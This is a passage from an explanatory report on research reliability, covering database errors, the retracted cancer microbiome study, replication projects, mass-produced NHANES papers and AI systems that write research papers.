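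Neither study can give an error rate for proteins in general, because Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies whose members are easy to confuse, and Rembeza and Engqvist chose a class that was easy to test. Rembeza and Engqvist also ran a broader computer search and found that nearly 18% of all sequences in BRENDA did not resemble any tested member of the class they were labelled with. Some of those labels may be right, since unrelated proteins sometimes carry out the same reaction. The search would also miss wrong labels on proteins that do resemble a tested member.

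### Why corrections do not reach the copies

Schnoes and colleagues went back to a random sample of 111 of the wrong entries to see whether anyone had fixed them. Three had a corrected label, one no longer had a label, and the other 107 (96%) had not changed.

Errors persist partly because some of the main databases are archives. GenBank, which stores DNA sequences, keeps each record as its submitter wrote it, and only the submitter can change it. Other databases, including UniProt, accept corrections from users, but correcting an entry there doesn't fix copies elsewhere. Goudey and colleagues note that entries often don't record where a label came from, so nobody can find all its copies. Uncorrected findings therefore accumulate even when researchers know about the original mistake.

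Copies can also make a wrong label look well supported. Holliday and colleagues describe "proof by repetition", the assumption that the most common label for a group of similar proteins must be the right one. Software that learns from the databases, including AI systems, can pick up the same errors.

Several databases now attach evidence codes, which show whether a label came from an experiment or from software and can also identify the source. Users can then rely only on tested proteins, and curators can trace a mistake to its copies. But adding codes to old entries is slow because someone has to check where each label came from.

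### Human DNA mistaken for cancer microbes

Databases can also be wrong about which species a piece of DNA comes from. Unfinished "draft" genomes of bacteria sometimes accidentally include stretches of human DNA. In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) found more than two million GenBank entries with DNA from the wrong species. Software treats some of this DNA as genes. An earlier study found 3,437 supposedly bacterial proteins that came from human DNA.

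Contaminated genomes contributed to a prominent false finding about cancer. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, published in *Nature*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial DNA and RNA in sequences from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. The sequences came from 18,116 samples covering 33 types of cancer. The researchers reported that most major types of cancer had a distinctive mix of microbes, in the blood as well as in the tumour. They also reported that machine-learning models could use these differences to tell one cancer from the rest, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy, which suggested that a blood test might detect cancer.

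Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious of a cancer microbiome study because many of its models relied on microbes that don't live in people, including ocean species. They reanalysed the data and found two errors, each enough to invalidate the study's conclusions (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*).

The first error was in counting the microbes. Nearly all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so researchers have to remove the human DNA before looking for anything else. Poore and colleagues kept the fragments that had not matched a human reference genome, but this left more than a million human fragments in an average sample. They compared all the fragments they had kept with 59,974 microbial genomes, many of them drafts, and did not include the human genome as a possible match. Human fragments matched the stray human DNA in the bacterial genomes,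 and the software counted them as bacteria.

In bladder cancer, for example, the original analysis found an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample. When Gihawi and colleagues used only finished bacterial genomes and added the human genome, they found 36.

The second error came from normalisation, an adjustment that makes samples from different laboratories comparable. Here it gave samples values that depended on the type of cancer. All 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero for a virus that infects shrimp. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low, so a model could identify most of these tumours from that number alone.

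*Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happened because the data for some types of cancer came from a single sequencing centre, so adjusting for the centre could add information about the cancer.

Gihawi and colleagues confirmed the problem using samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the counts contained no information about cancer. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original machine-learning code. The typical model still identified 94% of tumours of its own type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 were at least as accurate as the published ones.

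### The studies that used the data

More than a dozen other studies had already used the flawed data to report new links between microbes and cancer. One predicted breast cancer survival from 15 kinds of microbe, including one that lives in hot deep-sea vents. These studies shared the original paper's errors, so they didn't independently support it. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024), other papers had cited the 2020 paper 610 times, and it was central to the founding of the start-up Micronoma.

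The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing that they held up under updated methods and that a study of separate, carefully decontaminated samples supported them. *Nature* asked experts to review the dispute, and they confirmed that some findings were affected and that the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. The journal retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publication, with all its authors' agreement. Rob Knight, who led the research, called the retraction warranted but still said the main conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

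Later work mostly contradicts the broad claim. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the reanalysis to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. Steven Salzberg, who worked on both reanalyses, told ecancer that the team found no association between microbes and many types of cancer (*In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*). Because the two reanalyses share several authors, the second isn't fully independent confirmation of the first.

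Some reported links between microbes and cancer do hold up. Zhu and colleagues note that stricter methods still find human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, and that sequencing measurements of *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach samples agreed with those from a separate laboratory test. Both microbes were already known to cause cancer. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found that many widely reported links are statistically unreliable, but its laboratory experiments supported a role for one bacterium in oral cancer.

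Checking this claim was much quicker than checking the candidate genes for depression. The raw data were public, so Gihawi and colleagues didn't need to recruit patients. But the retraction did not automatically correct the papers that had used the data. Fifteen months after the original retraction, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew a paper on predicting patients' survival and response to drugs because they couldn't reproduce its results with updated methods. A month later, Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, published a notice about their paper on mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, because it had relied on the retracted study.

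## Replication projects in psychology and other sciences

Geneticists can often check an association in a second large, existing dataset. In psychology or cancer biology, someone usually has to run the experiment again, and researchers rarely do. Makel and colleagues (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched 100 leading psychology journals back to 1900 and found that about 1.6% of papers used the word "replication". After examining 500 articles, they judged that only 68% of the papers using the word were actual replications, which puts the replication rate at 1.07%. Most of these replications succeeded, but success was less common when the new paper shared no authors with the original.

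Estimates of how common replication is depend heavily on what counts as replication. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* sampled 1,224 psychology articles without searching a database first, and nearly 20% described repeating earlier methods or re-examining earlier findings in some way. Direct replications, which repeat one earlier study as closely as possible, are much rarer. *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* counted 169 among 84,834 articles from 2010 to 2021 (0.2%), or about 14 a year across 100 leading journals. For other fields, Agnoli et al. (2021) cite estimates, based on a broader definition, of 0.13% in education and 1.2% in marketing.

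So few findings in these fields were checked that nobody knew how many would replicate. To find out, large groups of researchers have, since about 2011, chosen samples of published findings and repeated as many of the original studies as they could.

### A hundred psychology studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. To stop the 270 researchers from picking easy targets, the coordinators released articles in small batches, in order of publication. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in its article and tested one key result. Teams asked the original authors for materials and comments, and registered their plans publicly before starting. The sample still wasn't random, because teams took on only 111 of the 158 available articles,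 and those left over often needed special equipment or unusual participants, such as macaques.

Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The replication teams judged that 39% of the findings had replicated. Success rates varied within psychology and were highest, at 53%, for studies of cognition in the journal *Psychological Science*.

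*Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports that the replications had an average power of 92% to detect the original effects. If all 97 positive findings had been true and their effects as large as reported, about 89 replications should have succeeded.

We can't tell from the 36% success rate alone whether most of the findings were false or most were true but exaggerated. If every effect was either exactly as large as reported or zero, about 63% of the findings were false. But a study with 92% power to detect an effect has only about 39% power if the real effect is half that size. So if all the effects had been real but half as large as reported, about 39% of replications would have succeeded, which is close to the observed 36%.

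### Why a failed replication does not prove a finding false

The same problem affects single findings. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, and a replication with 92% power fails. The chance that the finding is true drops to about 8%. If the real effect would be only half the reported size, the chance drops only to 38%. The replication may also have failed because it differed from the original study in some way that matters, or because the researchers made a mistake.

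In *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that such problems could explain most of the failures. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. To estimate how often a true finding would fail to replicate because of such differences and chance, they used data from Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories had each tried to repeat the same set of studies. They treated each laboratory's result as the original and found that only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with its data. They therefore expected about 34 of the 100 psychology replications to fail even if every original finding was true.

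They also argued that one attempt per finding was too few. Many Labs replicated 85% of its original findings when it pooled its data, but only 34% of its individual replications fell within the original study's confidence interval. Finally, the Open Science Collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed each replication plan. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the rest.

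Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that chance differences between laboratories should make effects larger about as often as smaller. The mismatches in Many Labs fit that pattern, but 83% of the psychology replications found smaller effects than the originals, and only 5% found clearly larger ones. Many Labs had also used a small, hand-picked set of classic and new findings. A similar project, Many Labs 3, confirmed only 30% of the findings it tested.

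Anderson and colleagues also replied that authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Of the roughly 29 plans without endorsement, 18 lacked it only because the original authors never responded. Gilbert and colleagues had given six examples of replications that differed from the original studies. The original authors had recommended or endorsed the changes in three of these, and a fourth had succeeded.

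The point about direction seems to rule out chance as the main explanation. But publication bias would also make original effects too large, without making them false, so the direction doesn't settle how many of the findings were true. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues said they were delighted that Anderson's group saw no grounds for pessimism, though the group had said the same about optimism.

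### Larger replications

Later projects tested whether more prestigious journals or more powerful replications would give better results. A 2018 project repeated 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, partly in response to criticism of the 2015 project, according to the University of Innsbruck's announcement of the results. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* reports that 13 of the 21 replications (62%) succeeded, and gives a success rate of 61% for a similar project in economics. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes the economics project as covering 18 experiments.

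Of 307 psychology replications, 64% succeeded. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that these include the original 100. Of those, 36% succeeded, so the rate among the other 207 must have been far higher. The choice of which findings to replicate makes a large difference to the success rate.

The broadest audit so far is SCORE, a program funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It started in 2019 and drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report replications of 274 claims from 164 of these papers, which date from 2009 to 2018. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance, and the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. Even so, only 49.3% of papers replicated,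 after adjusting for papers with several claims. Rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A replication with the median sample size of 545 would have about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, so some of the failed replications could have missed real effects that were much smaller than reported. In almost 10% of papers, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction. If there were no real effects, chance would produce this only about 2.5% of the time, so some of the reversals probably reflect real differences in setting or method.

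Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 definitions of a successful replication, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data, so the original result counted towards its own confirmation. Some of the lowest came from methods that count a replication as a failure if its effect is either much larger or much smaller than the original.

SCORE also tested findings without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), only 24% of 600 papers had data available. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, 74% gave at least approximately the same result and 54% matched it precisely. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own way to answer the original question with the original data. They reached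 the original conclusion 74% of the time. A paper that did well on one of these tests was only slightly more likely to do well on another, so checking the analysis takes less work than a replication but can't replace it.

### What replication rates suggest about prior odds

One explanation for the low success rates is that psychologists test many unlikely ideas. Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran prediction markets on 44 of the studies in the 2015 psychology project. Participants traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so the price of a contract reflected how likely they thought replication was. The paper used these forecasts to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true before anyone tested it. The median estimate was 9%, or prior odds of about 1 to 10.

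Ioannidis's formula shows how this could lead to a low replication rate. If a hypothesis has a 9% chance of being true, a positive result from a study with a power of 0.8 raises that chance to 61%. A replication with 92% power would then have a 57% chance of success. If the original study had a power of only 0.3, its positive result would raise the chance to 37%, and the replication would succeed about 36% of the time, which matches the 2015 result without assuming any bias.

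However, many other combinations would also match it. If the original researchers turned 10% of their negative results into positive ones, a 57% chance of replication would imply that the hypothesis initially had a 22% chance of being true, rather than 9%. So the 9% estimate depends on assumptions about the original studies as well as the traders' judgement.

That judgement does seem to have some predictive value. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four projects. The markets were right about 73% of the time, and surveys of researchers 66%, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right at most 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods were not consistently accurate, but they came from a program that began in 2019, so their results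 are probably a poor guide to current AI.

### What it costs to check a finding

Replication in a laboratory science can take years. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology aimed to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published from 2010 to 2012. It finished 50, from 23 papers, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021). The project ran from 2013 to 2020, completing about seven experiments a year. The whole process took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years, and experiments cost about $53,000 each.

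The team spent much of its effort finding out what the original researchers had done. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to design a replication without asking them. For 68% of the experiments, the team could not get any of the original data. For 32%, the original researchers were unhelpful or didn't respond. In one case, they agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the legal paperwork was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team had to make the DNA itself.

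The team also had problems in the laboratory, where only 25 of the 76 experiments it started worked without changes to the reviewed plan. One test of a brain cancer finding required cells that carried a particular gene, but the team couldn't get enough of the cells to carry it, even with new materials and advice from the original researchers. It eventually gave up, so the finding remains untested.

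Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, analysed the 50 finished experiments, which measured 158 effects. Among the positive effects that could be tested statistically, 43% were significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the replications were consistent with the originals. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the originals. When they combined five measures of success, 40% of positive effects replicated, compared with 80% of null effects, though there were only 15 null effects. The finished experiments may not be typical, because the team was more likely to finish an experiment when the original authors shared their materials and the methods worked.

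The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose 60 experiments by Brazilian laboratories, all using one of three common methods, and planned for three laboratories to repeat each one. According to eLife's interview *Reproducibility*, the project cost about 1.2 million reais, or $208,000. That is about $4,400 for each of the 47 experiments with at least one valid replication, a twelfth of the cost in cancer biology. In the first version of the results, success rates on five measures ranged from 15% to 45%. When the team combined the replications, 19% of the experiments gave a significant result.

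But the Brazilian project also lost much of its planned work. The laboratories produced data from 143 of the 180 replications, and a committee that hadn't seen the results rejected almost a third of those, for reasons such as departures from the plan or missing records. Results also varied widely between laboratories, although none of them knew the original result or had any reason to prefer a particular outcome. The coordinators concluded that the experiments' technical difficulty was probably part of the problem. They also found that most academic laboratories aren't used to following a fixed plan, so a country that wants to check important findings has to build teams with that skill, which takes time as well as money.

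### How slowly corrections arrive

By the time these projects reported, other researchers had had years to build on the original findings.

| Field | Original papers | Replication results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 2015 | 36% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 2010–2015 | 2018 | 62% |
| Cancer biology | 2010–2012 | 2021 | 43% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE) | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 49% |

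The success rates count significant results in the original direction. The rate for cancer biology is for positive effects, not whole papers.

Other researchers may have discovered some of the failures much earlier without telling anyone. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that students and junior researchers who can't recreate a well-known result often assume they made a mistake and move on. Other laboratories then repeat the same failure, which can go unreported for years. The institute hopes that AI will automate some replications, but expects this to work at first only for computational studies with shared data.

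Researchers keep citing many papers even after a journal has retracted them, as Errington and colleagues note. A failed replication gives readers less warning than a retraction, because the original paper usually stays in the journal with nothing to mark the dispute. Researchers also often take preclinical findings into clinical trials before another laboratory has repeated them. Errington and colleagues describe eight potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS that seemed to work in mice but failed in clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of participants. When another institute tested more than 100 such drugs in mice, it found no benefit from any of them.

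### Preregistration and registered reports

Preventing false findings may take less effort than detecting them afterwards. In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Readers can also see that a study took place, even if its results never appear.

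A registered report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, if the researchers follow the plan. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered this option. Errington and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers from the same journals. In the registered reports, 56% of the main results were negative, compared with 4% in the ordinary papers.

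If 44% of results are positive and 56% are negative, the method that Schimmack and Bartoš used for clinical trials implies that at most about 7% of the positive results are false, provided that no negative results are hidden and the analysis is unbiased. Applying the method directly to the ordinary papers would give a maximum of 0.2%, but that figure would be meaningless because so many negative results are probably missing.

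Registered reports may not have caused the whole difference, since researchers may choose them for riskier ideas or for replications. Reviewers can also still change their minds after seeing the results. In the cancer project, reviewers of one plan raised no concerns about using different cell lines from the original study. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested the cell lines as an explanation and wanted the result labelled inconclusive. The replication team refused. Because the journal had already accepted the plan, such objections were less likely to prevent publication. The journal accepted 17 of the 18 completed studies that the project submitted.

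Preregistration spread quickly in psychology and economics, but by 2021 it was still rare in basic laboratory biology, where it may be harder to do well. The Brazilian laboratories often broke their own plans because they had written them before trying the experiment. The coordinators told eLife that they would now allow a pilot experiment first. Some critics who accept that psychology has a serious problem still oppose rewarding preregistration with badges. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that such rewards repeat an old mistake. Campbell's law holds that people will game a measure once it brings rewards.

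Journals can also encourage replication directly. *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* found that journals with a policy of considering replications were about eight times more likely to publish them, though journals that already valued replication may have been more likely to adopt such a policy. It's too early to tell whether these reforms have made new findings more reliable. SCORE found no significant change in replication rates for papers published between 2009 and 2018, but many of the reforms were new or not yet in place then.

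## Mass-produced papers from a public health survey

Like a replication, an original experiment needs its own participants or materials, which limits how many findings a laboratory can report. Researchers who use public datasets don't have this limit. One of the most popular public datasets comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey. Since 2022, researchers have used it to produce hundreds of papers that follow the same formula.

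### How any two variables can become a paper

NHANES combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Each two-year survey aims to recruit a different group of about 10,000 people, so the data can't show how anyone's health changes. The 2021–2023 survey covered more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data without registering, and free packages for the programming languages R and Python will fetch and analyse them. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives NHANES its top mark for data access.

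To write a paper, a researcher can pick one factor, such as vitamin D, and one condition, such as depression, and run a standard analysis. They can then write another by changing the factor or the condition. With 700 variables, there are about 245,000 pairs to choose from. If the variables in every pair were unrelated, about 12,000 pairs would still be statistically significant at a threshold of 0.05.

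*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single condition. The search found 341 papers in 147 journals. About 4 a year came out on average from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search relied on a few words in the titles, so it probably missed many others.

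### Twenty-eight papers on depression

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. The papers linked depression to vitamin D, blood cadmium, poor dental health, an overactive bladder and many other things. Every paper reported a p-value below 0.05, and none corrected for the tests run in the other papers.

A single team testing 28 factors would normally have used a stricter threshold than 0.05. Even if none of the factors were linked to depression, 28 independent tests at 0.05 would produce 1.4 false positives on average, and at least one 76% of the time. But when 28 teams test one factor each, no team has an obvious reason to use a stricter threshold. The vitamin D paper's p-value of 0.032 is significant if it comes from the only test, but not after correcting for 28 tests.

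Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 papers as the work of one team and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings below 5%. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and looks for the highest rank, k, at which the p-value is no more than

**0.05 × k / [m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)]**

where m is the number of tests. Results up to that rank count as significant. With 28 tests, the sum in round brackets is about 3.93, so the limit for the 13th p-value is 0.0059. That p-value was 0.002, which passes. The 15th was 0.008, above its limit of 0.0068, and all the later ones fail too. So 13 of the 28 associations survive.

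The result depends on which correction is used. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the sum, which allows for any kind of correlation between tests. Without it, all 28 associations survive, because the highest p-value was 0.044 and its limit is 0.05. The same would happen with any list that contained only significant results. The correction should also include the negative results, but nobody knows how many there were.

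If researchers had tested 150 factors and found nothing for the other 122, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would still keep the same 13 associations. With 700 factors, it would keep 12. So 13 seems a reasonable estimate, even though Suchak and colleagues used 28 tests only because they couldn't find out how many had been run.

They expected their choice to be contentious. The 341 papers studied 138 conditions, and it isn't obvious why the correction should cover only depression. *Data Gluttony* (2025) points out that standard corrections were not designed for researchers who reuse a dataset one after another.

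The p-values also suggest a separate problem, that some researchers may have tried several analyses until one was significant. Of the 28 p-values, 12 were below 0.001, three were between 0.001 and 0.01, and 13 were between 0.02 and 0.044. Neither real effects nor chance alone would normally put so many of the higher values close to 0.05, but with so few papers the pattern may be a coincidence.

A factor can survive a correction without contributing to depression. Poverty can lead to both bad teeth and depression, for example, and people who are depressed may look after their teeth less. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful NHANES study, which found that the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three simpler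 papers reported the link, and together they had 30 citations, compared with two for the careful study.

### Choosing which years to analyse

A researcher can also choose which surveys to include. There were ten between 1999 and 2018, which makes 55 possible runs of consecutive surveys, each of which would give a slightly different p-value.

Suchak and colleagues looked at 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a measure of inflammation calculated from blood cell counts. Only four used all the available years of data. Two linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data were available for 1999–2020. The number of years left out varied. A paper on kidney stones omitted only the last two, whereas one on obesity used 2011–2018 when it could have started in 1999.

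Some authors may have had innocent reasons for dropping years. The survey may not have recorded another measurement they needed in those years, or they may have copied the date range from an earlier paper. But if they don't explain the choice, readers can't tell whether they made it before or after seeing the results.

### The same analysis published again

Maupin and colleagues checked 3,465 NHANES papers published between January 2021 and July 2025 and found 411 that tested the same factor against the same condition as at least one other paper. They ignored small differences in age range or survey years when matching papers. Six papers in one year linked an oxidative balance score to chronic kidney disease. The number of duplicated papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

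The 411 papers covered 156 pairings, so if the first paper on each counts as original, the other 255 were repeats. Repeats like these use largely the same data, so they aren't replications, and six positive papers on a pairing provide little more evidence than one.

Maupin and colleagues also asked AI models to rewrite three of the duplicated analyses so that plagiarism software wouldn't detect the copying. They changed the numbers to fit a slightly different group of people, and spent about two hours on each paper. The software found overall similarity of 14% to 26%, with no more than 5% from any one source, which would not normally cause concern. The experiment shows that this kind of copying is easy, but it doesn't show that anyone had done it. Maupin and colleagues don't claim that the three papers would have got past a good editor.

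### Other datasets and Mendelian randomisation

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar surges in papers using 36 health and biomedical datasets. It forecast how many papers would use each dataset in 2025, based on the trend from 2014 to 2022. Nine datasets were clearly above their forecasts. Together they appeared in 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Papers on genomics, used as a comparison, increased by a factor of only 1.4.

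| Dataset | Contents | 2025 papers as a multiple of 2022 | Year of surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 | 2023 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2 | 2023 |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic and health data | 5.5 | 2023 |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6 | 2024 |
| TriNetX | Patient records | 8.0 | 2025 |
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics | 17.4 | 2025 |

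Papers in excess of the forecast aren't necessarily bad, and some datasets attracted more research for good reasons. UK Biobank, for example, also among the nine, had released new data. But titles had also become more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of CDC WONDER paper titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

Many of the FinnGen papers use Mendelian randomisation, which tests whether a trait causes a disease by using genetic variants that affect the trait. People inherit these variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without them is a bit like running a randomised trial. In the two-sample version, a researcher takes the variants' effects on, say, cholesterol from one genome-wide study and their effects on a disease from another. Both sets of results are often free online, so researchers can also do this for almost any trait and disease. Even if the genetic associations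 are reliable, the conclusion can be wrong if the variants affect the disease in some way other than through the trait.

According to *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025), journal editors and reviewers reported a flood of superficial papers of this kind in 2024. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of FinnGen papers with "causal" in the title rose from 17% to 31%.

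### How much of this is due to AI

The evidence that AI caused the surge is mostly its timing, which fits only partly. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, but that year already had about eight times as many formulaic NHANES papers as an average earlier year. Ready-made code better explains the start of the rise, though AI may well have accelerated it later. Papers using other datasets also started to surge in different years, so people may have discovered the datasets one by one.

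Looking for AI-written text doesn't help much, because so many researchers now use AI to write. The news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) cites an analysis which estimated that language models were used in 52% of the 2024 papers in a large biomedical archive and 77% of those from 2025. Detection tools can't tell a paper that AI wrote from one where AI only corrected the grammar.

It is also unclear who produces the formulaic papers. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that write papers and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. Maupin and colleagues argue that nothing else plausibly explains the surge in duplicates, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills from researchers using AI outside their own field. Duplicates would also become more common if many more independent teams chose from the same few fashionable measures.

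Of the 316 formulaic NHANES papers from 2021 to 2024, 292 had a primary author based in China, compared with 2 of 25 in the previous seven years. Suchak and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to incentives in China, or to a few groups writing many of the papers. But the growth in TriNetX papers came mainly from US medical schools, so pressure to publish probably has similar effects outside China.

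### What publishers did

Frontiers, which published 22% of the 341 papers, was one of the first publishers to act. In July 2024 it began requiring Mendelian randomisation studies of health datasets to include independent validation, and editors rejected those without it before peer review. Submissions fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025, according to the publisher's own account, *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025). In May 2025 Frontiers extended an explicit version of the rule to simple analyses of NHANES and other public data. Authors must now add new experiments or data from their own institution.

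*AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026) reports that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in 2025 for being simple queries of public data, including over 3,000 that used NHANES. The publisher PLOS also tightened its standards for the research question and the age of the data. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the rejection rate for such papers at PLOS's largest journal, *PLOS ONE*, rose from 40% to 94%.

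These rules save reviewers a lot of work, since an editor can apply them without checking whether a finding is true. Asking for new data is also sensible because it can work like a replication. But the figures cover only two publishers. Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and Maupin and colleagues suspect that the rules diverted many of these papers instead of preventing them. Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that researchers were abandoning any of the nine datasets in 2025.

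The rules may also keep out good work. Ide and Nakayama think a 94% rejection rate seems high and worry that it will discourage exploratory research, especially if editors mistake inexperience for dishonesty. A team without a laboratory or patients of its own may have no new data to add. PLOS itself says careful studies of public datasets are important for measuring how common a condition is and for suggesting hypotheses. Suchak and colleagues thought many of the associations in their sample were still of scientific interest.

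Data providers could instead control access to their data. Ide and Nakayama point to Japanese surveys that invite researchers to collaborate rather than releasing all their data openly. Suchak and colleagues want providers to give each project a number that its papers must quote. Spick and colleagues also propose compulsory preregistration, which would show how many tests researchers had planned. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, put more weight on openness because it lets others check for fraud.

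Restricting access doesn't seem to be enough by itself to prevent surges. CHARLS, a Chinese survey of ageing, requires researchers to apply; MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records, requires credentials; and TriNetX requires an institutional licence. All three were among the nine datasets with surges.

Spick and colleagues also suggest treating simple associations in open datasets as if they were already available online, and therefore not worth a paper. Someone could make them available for NHANES by calculating the association between every pair of variables and publishing the results in a single table. Readers would then know how many tests were run, and could see the negative results too.

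## AI systems that write research papers

The formulaic health papers relied on existing data from a government survey. An AI system that works on computing problems can generate its own data, because its experiments are programs that it can write and run. It can go from an idea to a finished paper with little human direction. Most of these systems have so far studied machine learning.

### From topic to manuscript

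The best-known early example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced it with experiments in three areas of machine learning, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The system proposes research ideas. It can start from a topic and working code that people supply, or search more widely without them.
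2. It writes code to test an idea and runs the experiments.
3. It analyses the data and draws the graphs.
4. It writes the manuscript.
5. It reviews the manuscript, as a conference reviewer would.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) presents Sakana's successor system, which divides the work among AI agents that run in parallel. The agents plan the experiments, then compare the new method with existing ones and remove parts of it one at a time to find out which matter. A controlling program checks each stage against a list of requirements. People can steer the system or leave it to work alone, though the paper warns that fully autonomous agents tend to explore a narrow range of ideas and chase small improvements.

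Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, put the cost of a paper written by AI Scientist at about $15. They also describe FARS, another AI researcher, which ran for 228 hours and wrote 100 papers, or one every 2.3 hours. Improving a paper can cost more than writing one. The system in *AppliedScientist* (2026) puts an existing paper through five rounds of AI review and runs new experiments along the way, for about $65 and nine hours of computing.

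Each replication in the cancer biology project cost about $53,000, enough to produce roughly 3,500 AI Scientist papers. The comparison is imperfect because laboratory work costs far more than running programs, but it gives some idea of how cheap producing a paper has become.

### How the papers fared in review

One AI Scientist manuscript passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. That is a low bar, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper that researchers produced with a development version of The Agentic Scientist.

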